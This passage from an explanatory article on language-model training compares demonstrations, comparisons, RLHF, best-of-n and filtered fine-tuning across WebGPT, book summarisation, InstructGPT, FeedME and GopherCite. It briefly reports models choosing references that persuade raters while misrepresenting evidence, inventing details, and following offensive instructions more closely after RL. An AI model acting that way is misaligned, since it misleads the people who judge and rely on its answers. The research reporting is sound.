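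The 175B RL model in WebGPT stopped at a KL divergence of about 12 from the SFT model, measured over a whole browsing session. This was almost four times the divergence of best-of-64, yet the RL model improved less. The same KL divergence can bring different gains under the two methods, as the separate formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted for them also imply.

Best-of-n becomes impractical at larger KL divergences because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that RL on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach that divergence.

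### Summarising novels in pieces

Judging a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel, which took OpenAI's labellers more than 12 hours on average. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by splitting the task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. These two steps repeated until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from earlier in the story.

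Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, either a passage or a set of shorter summaries. They could therefore supervise every step without knowing the book, but a mistake in an early summary can pass through all the later steps. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model had only the short passage, and its summary turned the request into a marriage proposal.

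The training followed the method used for Reddit summaries. To test the results, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. At 175B parameters, the RL models scored significantly higher than the SFT model. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries. The RL models had learned from many more labels than the SFT model, so this comparison could not separate the effect of the type of data from the effect of its amount.

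### The same number of labels

Wu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on summaries of passages from the start of each book. They trained 6B SFT models on roughly 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then collected about 5,000 comparisons of the first model's summaries and about 10,000 of the second's, and trained each of those two models with one round of RL. They could then compare SFT and RL models that had used about the same total number of labels.

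With 10,000 labels, split evenly between demonstrations and comparisons, the RL model performed about as well as the SFT model with the same number of labels. With 20,000 labels, again split evenly, the RL model was significantly better. Demonstrations had diminishing returns, and somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, an additional comparison became more useful than an additional demonstration.

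Accounting for labelling time makes comparisons more favourable. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4 more, and comparing two summaries took 1.5, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes in total and a single comparison took 4. But labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage in all three possible pairs. This spread the reading time across the comparisons and reduced the expected time to 2.3 minutes per comparison, though the measured time was 1.8 minutes.

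| Starting point | Labels added | Approximate labelling time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations | 5,000 demonstrations | 540 hours | About equal to adding comparisons |
| 5,000 demonstrations | 5,000 comparisons | 150 hours | About equal to adding demonstrations |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | Worse |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 10,000 comparisons | 300 hours | Better |

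The hours in the table are the number of labels multiplied by the measured time per label. After 5,000 demonstrations, collecting comparisons was already a better use of time than collecting more demonstrations, because it produced the same result in less than a third of the time. The experiment included no RL model with fewer demonstrations, so comparisons could have become the better use of time even earlier.

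How much time labellers save by comparing outputs instead of writing demonstrations depends on the task. A demonstration took 3.6 times as long as a comparison when summarising book passages, but only 1.5 times as long in WebGPT. Labellers can compare several summaries after reading a passage once, but each web answer has its own references to check.

### Controls and remaining confounds

Both projects replaced Reddit's free summaries with demonstrations from paid, trained people. In the book project, the same labellers provided the demonstrations and the ratings under the same guidelines, so the SFT model was no longer learning from writers with different aims. The instructions also asked labellers to judge how well each summary used its length, and Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on the quality scores. They also tested several sampling temperatures for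 the SFT models to avoid putting them at a disadvantage.

Apart from the test against Reddit answers, the evaluations used the same kind of judgement that had trained the reward models. WebGPT's labellers checked whether sources supported a claim, but did not have to research whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives a model an incentive to choose references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The best model's answers were only about as factually accurate as those of its demonstrators.

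Neither project compared the methods using equal computation. The 68% result for WebGPT compares the best of 64 attempts with a single attempt, and RL adds a compute-intensive stage of training in both projects. Comparing methods at equal labelling time makes sense if people are the main expense, but it ignores the extra computation.

The book experiment also relies on very few training runs. Its error bars reflect variation in the labels but not variation between RL runs, which may have been considerable. A final 175B model trained on more data from whole books was noticeably worse than the previous one. The team had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug or chance differences between runs.

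Every RL model in both projects was first trained on thousands of demonstrations, so the experiments measured the value of adding comparisons to a model that could already do the task. Neither team varied the writers' skill, though someone who can recognise a good summary may be unable to write one as good. Fewer demonstrations from better writers might have moved the crossover.

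## InstructGPT (2022)

WebGPT and the book models each learned a single task. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used the same sequence of demonstrations, reward model and PPO to train GPT-3 on whatever customers asked it to do through the API. The API gives outside developers access to OpenAI's models. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well candidates recognised sensitive content and agreed with the researchers' rankings. The contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked model answers and did the main evaluations of the finished models.

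### Three sets of prompts

GPT-3's customers seldom typed plain instructions, so OpenAI first asked contractors to write some. It trained an early model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in early 2021. Most later prompts came from customers using that model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening, took no more than about 200 from any one customer, and put no customer's prompts in both the training and test sets. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were general questions, and 11% asked for ideas.

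| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | One demonstration each |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers each |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | None |

Only 11% of the prompts for SFT came from customers, compared with 80% for the reward model and 100% for PPO. Labellers judged the models mainly on customers' prompts, so the SFT model had trained on far fewer prompts like those in the test than the PPO model had.

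The demonstrations were also less varied than their number suggests. Contractors wrote some instructions with several example questions and answers, and the team made several training items from each instruction by changing which examples appeared. Many demonstrations were very short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

### From rankings to comparisons

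A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair. The 33,207 rankings therefore contained between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties.

These comparisons overlap heavily. Once a labeller has ranked answer A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds nothing new. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could hold.

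When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the comparisons from one ranking into the same update and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each answer only once.

The reward model learned only from the rankings, not from the labellers' ratings. The team used the same 6B reward model for all sizes of language model, because training a 175B reward model was sometimes unstable.

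### The training runs

The team trained the SFT model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The model was overfitting after the first pass, as measured by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes improved both its reward-model scores and labellers' ratings of its answers. The team therefore chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

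PPO started from a separate SFT run that made only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. PPO then trained on 256,000 sampled answers, about eight for each prompt, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02. The team also trained a variant called PPO-ptx, which continued to learn from pretraining text during PPO. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

Training the 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. PPO-ptx took 60, about 12 times as much, but pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. In its January 2022 blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI argues that such a small amount of further training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. These figures exclude the cost of the labellers.

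### What labellers preferred

Labellers liked the original GPT-3's answers least. They liked its answers more when the prompt included a carefully chosen set of examples, more again after SFT, and most after PPO. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO training made little difference to these preferences. Labellers also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3.

| Comparison between 175B models | Win rate of the first model |
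|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT against SFT | 73.4 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT against the FLAN model | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT against the T0 model | 79 ± 4% |
| FLAN model against SFT | 29.8 ± 2% |
| T0 model against SFT | 26.8 ± 2% |

The 73.4% win rate against SFT is the important result for comparing judgements with demonstrations. The better-known 85% measures the effect of the whole training process, including what the model learned from demonstrations.

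The test used prompts that customers had written for an early InstructGPT model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single strength score, the win rates against SFT imply that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time, but labellers preferred it only 78% of the time. The prediction for T0 is similarly too high. A win rate against a single opponent is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model has improved.

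### A million public examples

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, that researchers rewrote as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained one 175B GPT-3 model on each collection, using roughly a million examples per model. On customers' prompts, both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with examples in its prompt.

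The paper describes the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, but labellers preferred the SFT model's answers more than 70% of the time. Training for longer on the same data would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward-model score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for this result. Public datasets mostly cover tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also hard to make public datasets as varied as real requests.

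This comparison between two kinds of supervised data shows that results for "demonstrations" depend heavily on which demonstrations a team uses. Fewer than 13,000 answers from trained contractors were more useful than a million examples of poorly matched tasks. If the team had used only FLAN or T0 as a supervised baseline, PPO's advantage would have looked larger.

### Where the SFT model did better

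Closed-domain prompts, such as requests for a summary, should be answered using only information in the text provided. The paper reports that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to these prompts, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures leave out the SFT model, although people often quote them as evidence that RLHF reduces fabrication.

OpenAI's blog post, which combines results across model sizes, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Neither the paper nor the post explains why their figures for InstructGPT differ. By either figure, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the SFT model. All of the improvement over GPT-3 came from SFT, and the further training reversed part of it. This result fits poorly with the theory that SFT teaches a model to guess.

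One possible cause is the ranking instructions. While collecting training data, the team told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed this order for the final evaluation. A reward model trained on the earlier rankings could therefore favour a fuller answer with an invented detail over a shorter one without it.

Length probably matters too, since a short answer leaves less room for made-up details. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The demonstrator listed nine ingredients and misspelled the first. InstructGPT began with a baking instruction, then listed ingredients with amounts, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef. Its list looks more useful, but neither the instruction nor the amounts were in the recipe.

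Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful text, using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that a model has to continue. Labellers judged how three 175B models continued 1,729 of these openings, with and without an instruction to be respectful. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers also liked its continuations least and found them the least natural. Very short text can easily avoid giving offence, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model may have written text that was very short or degenerate.

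Automatic toxicity scores, on which lower is better, show a further difference between the models:

| Instruction to the 175B model | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

When asked to be respectful, the SFT and PPO-ptx models were about equally toxic. Both PPO models became far more toxic when asked for offensive text, while the SFT model changed much less. PPO had made the model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones. The team had deliberately left training the model to refuse such requests for later work.

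PPO did better than SFT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, automatic scoring rated 51.5% of the 175B SFT model's answers as true, but only 27.1% as both true and informative. For PPO without pretraining text, the figures were 75.5% and 75.2%. Almost half of the SFT model's true answers were therefore uninformative, compared with almost none of PPO's. The size of PPO's lead is uncertain because, according to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scores overstated its gains. In human evaluation, the PPO models showed a small but significant improvement over GPT-3.

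SFT on demonstrations also accounted for about three quarters of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 in how often labellers considered answers appropriate for a customer assistant. OpenAI reported rates of 81.1% for GPT-3, 88.0% for SFT and 90.2% for InstructGPT.

### Losses on public benchmarks

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some other tasks, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The scores below are for 175B models with worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better.

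| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC: a conversation about a passage | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP: passage questions that need reasoning with numbers | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

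Plain PPO lost far more performance than SFT on every task except HellaSwag, and SFT slightly outperformed GPT-3 on two of the five tasks. Choosing between SFT and plain PPO would therefore have meant weighing answers that labellers preferred against performance on other tasks.

PPO-ptx reduces the trade-off by adding a third term to the objective:

PPO-ptx objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) + γ · E[log p(z)].

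Here z is a piece of GPT-3's pretraining text and log p(z) is its log probability under the model. At each update, the team added the gradient from PPO to the gradient from next-token training on the pretraining text, multiplying the second by γ = 27.8. They used eight times as many pieces of pretraining text as sampled answers, which made training take twice as long as with plain PPO.

This remedy recovered most of the losses. In the table, PPO-ptx matches GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and beats it on HellaSwag, but remains behind on DROP and translation. Without worked examples in the prompt, it is also behind on SQuADv2, scoring 59.9 to GPT-3's 64.3.

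A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3B model, the team raised the coefficient to 2.0, 100 times its normal value, and measured divergence from the original GPT-3. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty measures changes only in answers to the training prompts, which cover a far narrower range of language than pretraining text. If few of those prompts ask for a translation from French, the model can become much worse at translating with little increase in the penalty.

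The remedy also complicates the comparison with SFT. The SFT baseline was trained without pretraining text mixed in, and its benchmark scores might have dropped less with it.

### Data, selection and algorithm

The 73.4% win rate comes from comparing two complete training recipes. PPO's recipe included a new algorithm and 33,207 rankings that the SFT model never learned from. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how long the labels took, so we cannot calculate, as for web answers and books, what contractors would have achieved by spending the same hours writing more demonstrations.

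The prompts are another confound. A fairer SFT baseline would have been trained on thousands more demonstrations of responses to customers' requests. These might have helped more than the average existing demonstration, because the test also used customers' requests.

Model selection, by contrast, may have made PPO's lead smaller than it would have been over a baseline that used demonstrations alone. The team chose the SFT model using the reward model, so that model benefited somewhat from the rankings. Selecting by loss on held-out demonstrations would have favoured a much earlier stopping point and, judging by the team's own tests, a model that labellers liked less. The team also used the reward model to choose the FLAN and T0 models and the examples in GPT-3's prompt, which two of the researchers had competed to write. For the final PPO models, however, the team chose between runs using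 ratings from people, a more direct guide to the final test.

Since PPO started from a different SFT run, the win rate does not measure the effect of adding PPO to the baseline model. This probably matters little, because PPO's results were not very sensitive to the starting model when the team varied the number of passes through the demonstrations (one or two) and the amount of pretraining text.

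The choice of judges is less of a problem than in the Reddit experiments, because the contractors who ranked answers had also written the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues also hired new labellers who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and their preferences were similar to those of the original group. The team then divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth with 69.6%. PPO's advantage therefore did not come only from learning a few people's tastes, though all of these labellers came from the same two hiring services.

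It is unclear how much answer length affected the ratings, because Ouyang and colleagues report no correction for it like the one in the Reddit experiments. The SFT model had learned from very short demonstrations, so its answers may often have been too brief for requests that needed more. But the final instructions told labellers to mark down long or rambling answers, which should have limited any tendency to give higher ratings for length alone.

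The paper also does not test best-of-n sampling from the SFT model, a method that had beaten RL in WebGPT. Because best-of-n uses the reward model without PPO, this test would have shown how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

Running SFT on the answers that labellers had ranked first would have removed the need for a reward model as well. By the n/(n + 1) rule for best-of-n, a labeller's favourite of four to nine answers from one model should beat another answer from that model 80% to 90% of the time, which is above InstructGPT's 73.4%. But the rule assumes that judges always agree, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To reach that rate, the trained model would also have had to match the quality of the chosen answers on new prompts.

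Ouyang and colleagues list this kind of method, "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data", among the alternatives for others to explore. They did not try it in the paper, although the InstructGPT models OpenAI was selling at the time used a slightly different training method from the one the paper describes.

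## FeedME and training on top-rated answers (2022)

OpenAI called this other method, a form of filtered fine-tuning, FeedME. OpenAI appears to have published only a one-line description of it, in its "Model index for researchers", a web page that listed the models on its API and how it had trained them. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the line, which describes supervised fine-tuning on "human-written demonstrations and on model samples rated 7/7 by ..." for overall quality. Mukobi and colleagues expand the name to "feedback made easy".

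The description implies five steps:

1. Earlier models write answers to a set of prompts.
2. Labellers rate the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7.
3. OpenAI keeps the answers rated 7 and discards the rest.
4. It adds demonstrations that people wrote.
5. It runs SFT on the combined set, treating a retained sample in the same way as a demonstration.

There is no reward model and no reinforcement learning in these steps. FeedME also makes use of the ratings, which InstructGPT's reward model ignored.

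### What a top-mark filter keeps

A filter that accepts only 7s favours easy prompts, because it can keep every answer to one prompt and none to another. Suppose models write four answers to each of two prompts, and each answer has a 60% chance of a 7 on the easy prompt and a 2% chance on the hard one. On average, the easy prompt contributes 2.4 training examples and the hard prompt 0.08, or 30 times fewer. The hard prompt has a 92% chance of contributing none. A model trained with RLHF could still learn from the hard prompt, because a reward model can score a poor answer above a worse one.

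Demonstrations can cover prompts on which every sample failed. But OpenAI's description gives no minimum rating for demonstrations, so weak ones may have entered the training set along with the samples rated 7.

Filtering for top-rated answers can keep improving a model only while labellers give better answers the top mark more often than worse ones. If an excellent answer gets a 7 in 90% of cases and a good one in 60%, each round multiplies the odds of the excellent answer over the good one by 1.5, so after five rounds the odds would be 7.6 times as high. If labellers always give both answers a 7, the filter keeps both, and repeating the process never changes their relative frequency.

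Mukobi and colleagues used comparisons instead of ratings to train what they called a FeedME model. They ran SFT on LLaMA-7B with the preferred answer from each of 49,516 pairs. This method has no fixed standard of quality, since it keeps the better answer even when both are bad. When they continued training the model with RLHF or with their own filtering method, its reward-model scores rose only marginally. SFT on the preferred answers may have already captured most of what could be learned from this reward model, or both methods may have worked badly from that starting point.

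### OpenAI's instruction-following models

In the index, OpenAI listed FeedME as the training method for four models: text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001. Davinci was OpenAI's name for the 175B version of GPT-3, and curie and babbage were smaller versions. The main davinci models that followed instructions appeared in this order:

| Model | On the API | Training after pretraining |
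|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | SFT on demonstrations alone |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Late November 2022 | PPO against a reward model trained on comparisons |

Two models with the same training method in the last column may still differ considerably. OpenAI built text-davinci-001 on GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 on a newer pretrained model, GPT-3.5. It also warned that models with the same listed method might have been trained on different data.

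OpenAI did not publish how many demonstrations or rated samples it used, in what proportions it mixed them, what share of the samples earned a 7, or how many passes it made through the data. It also published no ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect. The most useful one would have compared FeedME with SFT on the demonstrations alone, starting from the same pretrained model. Without that comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much training on the samples rated 7 helped. The win rates in the InstructGPT paper don't answer this question, because they describe models that OpenAI trained with PPO.

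### How outsiders came to assume RLHF

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as RLHF and announced that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API. In a note to that sentence, OpenAI explained that the deployed models were updated versions trained on the same human feedback data, but by a "similar but slightly different training method" that it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication. No such publication seems to have followed. The note predates text-davinci-002, so readers who later applied it to that model were extrapolating.

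Many people outside OpenAI assumed the API models were the ones in the paper. One of them wrote a forum post that blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's narrow range of answers. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the same writer's correction, reported that several credible sources had said OpenAI did not use RLHF for this model. The writer had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had corrected the assumption. The writer found OpenAI's note only on the day of the correction.

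The index probably dates from late November or early December 2022, though later accounts sometimes say October. The correction, whose writer knew of no index, was probably online by 23 November, because another forum post that links to it carries that date. A later comment under the correction announces that OpenAI has "just released" a description of its models, including text-davinci-003, which came out only a few days before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. The data-labelling company Scale also cited the index when it introduced text-davinci-003. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* called the new model "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model" and contrasted it with the supervised training of its predecessor. An earlier version of the index could have existed in October, but the comment makes this unlikely.

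The mix-up also appeared in research papers. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues credited FeedME to the InstructGPT paper, in which Ouyang and colleagues had only suggested that others try similar methods.

In February 2025, a user on the same forum accused OpenAI of lying about how it trained text-davinci-002. Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that this model was the InstructGPT of the paper, and that a careful reader of its documents would not have concluded that it was. This second user conceded that the mistake was easy to make, and that individual researchers had done more than OpenAI to correct it. The accuser then asked for one example of someone who had understood the announcement correctly before the index appeared, and maintained that OpenAI had been at the very least extremely misleading.

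OpenAI's note partly supports the defence, because OpenAI disclosed there that the methods differed. But "slightly different" is a strange description of a method that leaves out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both sets of models. A careful reader in early 2022 could have known that the API models were not the ones in the paper, but not that they lacked the technique the announcement was about.

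### The models that wrote the samples

FeedME may nevertheless have passed on some effects of RLHF. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* had asked Jan Leike, one of the two OpenAI researchers who wrote the January announcement, which models produced the samples that labellers rated. Leike answered, "A mix of previously trained models," and added that probably very few samples, if any, came from base models, which have only been pretrained. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, which could have learned from demonstrations, PPO or previous rounds of FeedME.

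Indirect evidence suggests that PPO models wrote some of the answers rated 7. Ouyang and colleagues state that most of the answers in their comparisons came from supervised models and some from PPO models. According to OpenAI's note, the deployed models used the same human feedback data. If the 7s came from that data, PPO models probably wrote a few of them.

The filtering formula shows what would follow. For a given prompt, let h(y) be the probability that a demonstrator writes answer y, m(y) the probability that the mix of earlier models produces it, and q(y) its chance of a 7. If demonstrations make up a share λ of the training examples for that prompt, then SFT aims at

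FeedME target: λ · h(y) + (1 − λ) · m(y) · q(y) / Q,

where Q is the sum of m(y) · q(y) over all answers. If some of the earlier models had trained with RLHF, then m(y) already favours answers that a reward model scored highly. SFT would copy that preference even though the final stage never used the reward model.

The filter also passes a larger share of answers from the better models. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, 23% of the starting model's answers passed. About 39% of the answers from the RLHF model with β = 1 would pass, because it gives C more often. If the RLHF model wrote a fifth of the samples, it would supply about 30% of those that passed. C would make up 61% of the passing samples, compared with 52% if the starting model had written every sample.

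Another commenter argued that the methods still differ because a model in RLHF keeps learning from its own new answers, so each update changes the answers it will learn from next, while a model in FeedME copies a fixed set. The commenter therefore suspected that any unwanted habits in text-davinci-002 had come from RLHF-trained models that wrote its training samples. Testing this would require training several models in different ways on known data, which outsiders could not do with OpenAI's models.

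People also disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning. Some include repeated sampling, rating and fine-tuning, since this process makes highly rated answers more likely. Others reserve the term for algorithms that can identify which steps led to a good result, and regard filtered fine-tuning as imitation. Under either definition, text-davinci-002 learned from rated model answers as well as people's writing, even if it is labeled "not RLHF".

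### GopherCite: approved samples, then reinforcement learning

DeepMind documented a similar method in much more detail. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, which was based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to support each answer with a quotation. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model text from the resulting pages. The model wrote an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from it, and a program forced the quotation to match the page exactly.

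The team put a few worked examples in Gopher's prompt and had it generate tens of thousands of answers, rather than paying people to write demonstrations. Contractors judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply, and supported, meaning the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. The team began with about 5,000 high-quality samples and ran SFT only on samples that passed both tests. As with FeedME, model-written answers became training targets because people had approved of them. However, GopherCite's filter used two yes-or-no judgements instead of FeedME's mark out of 7, and the team added no human-written answers.

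SFT lasted only 60 updates of 128 examples each, because the team wanted to preserve the variety of Gopher's answers and its general abilities. After this training, Gopher produced exact quotations about 75% of the time, even without the program that forced them to match the source.

Next, they trained a 7B reward model on 33,242 comparisons, and also trained it to predict whether an answer would pass both tests. They used it for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning with the A2C algorithm (instead of PPO) and a KL penalty. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, on 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection that WebGPT also used.

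| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with examples in the prompt, writing its own quotations | Not tested | 20.7% |
| SFT on approved samples, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| SFT followed by RL, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT with best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| RL with best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |
| Reference answers and evidence from people | 83.5% | None available |

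Training on approved samples raised the ELI5 score from 20.7% to 36.4%. This is GopherCite's closest result to the missing FeedME ablation, although it compares SFT with prompting rather than with demonstrations. Raters approved of more results, 42.1%, when Gopher was prompted to write only the answer and a program searched for a closely matching passage. This system produced eight candidates per question and selected one by how well its passage matched. SFT on approved samples had therefore taught the model to quote for itself, but a single answer from it was no better than the simpler system's output.

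Reinforcement learning raised the number of approved answers by 12 on each set of questions, from 58 to 70 and from 44 to 56. Either gain alone could plausibly be due to chance, since each score has a 90% margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points, but two gains of the same size make chance a less likely explanation. Best-of-64 had a larger effect, raising the SFT model's totals to 92 and 70. The SFT model could evidently produce many more good answers than it gave at the first attempt, and the reward model could often find them.

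These results probably understate what SFT on approved samples can achieve. The team used it mainly to teach the quotation format and kept it as short as possible. A longer run, or further rounds of sampling and filtering, might have closed part of the gap with RL. The RL model also benefited from 33,242 comparisons that were not used to train the SFT model, so, as with InstructGPT, the two models differed in both data and algorithm.

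When there were many samples to choose from, RL scored lower than SFT on Natural Questions but higher on ELI5. Menick and colleagues suggest that RL may have scored lower on Natural Questions because they had used more ELI5 questions during RL and because RL had made the answers less varied, which Nakano and colleagues also suspected in WebGPT.

It is also unclear whether any of GopherCite's SFT data came from models trained with RL. In their overview, Menick and colleagues describe a cycle, completed six times, in which raters judge answers from the best current models and the approved answers go into the next round of SFT. But their description of the SFT stage mentions only samples from the initial prompting of Gopher. The 60 updates used 7,680 examples, slightly less than one pass through the data according to the paper, so the final training set must have been larger than the original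 5,000. If the extra examples came from later models, some of those models may have been trained with a reward model, as may have happened with FeedME.

The paper doesn't test how Gopher would have performed if trained on good demonstrations. In preliminary experiments, the team converted human annotations from Natural Questions into training answers, and the resulting models were poor and gave answers with little variety. But those annotations were short answers paired with Wikipedia passages, and the annotators hadn't written them to show a model how to do this task.

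Keeping a separate reward model also let the team have the system reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a chosen threshold. When it attempted about 70% of the questions, approval rose above 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. Refusing to answer when the SFT or RL model assigned its answer a low probability worked less well. A method like FeedME uses ratings to choose its training data but does not produce a model that can score new answers.

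Both filtering and reward models also depend on what the raters approve. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of answers from the SFT model with best-of-16 to be plausible and supported. When raters saw the answers without the quotations but alongside suggested correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine, and the answer counted as both plausible and supported.

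### Improving summaries before copying them

A rating doesn't show how to improve a bad answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) studied what written comments could add. They took 100 Reddit posts and had the 175B InstructGPT model on OpenAI's API summarise each one. They wrote feedback on each summary, and the same model used it to write 20 revised versions. A separate program converted the feedback and each revision into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the researchers kept the revision closest to the feedback. This works because feedback often describes what a better summary would contain. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions.

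Unlike FeedME, this method involves no human approval of the final training answers. People influence the answers through their comments, and a measure of similarity does the selecting. Evaluators compared the resulting summaries of 100 new posts with those that Reddit users had written:

| Source of the summary | Win rate over Reddit users' summaries (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.0 ± 3.9% |
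| InstructGPT | 35.0 ± 4.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries | 44.0 ± 5.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the selected revisions | 51.0 ± 5.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training on summaries that had not been revised using feedback. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 100 of InstructGPT's unselected first summaries raised its win rate by 25 percentage points, and training on the revisions instead added another 7. When evaluators compared the two fine-tuned models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57 ± 5% of the time. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

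There is stronger evidence that the feedback improved the training answers themselves. Evaluators preferred the selected revisions to the first summaries 67.0 ± 3.1% of the time. About 72% of these revisions incorporated points from the feedback, compared with 15% of those InstructGPT wrote without seeing it. Using feedback this way required a large model. In a separate test, Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The 175B GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 6.7 billion parameters.

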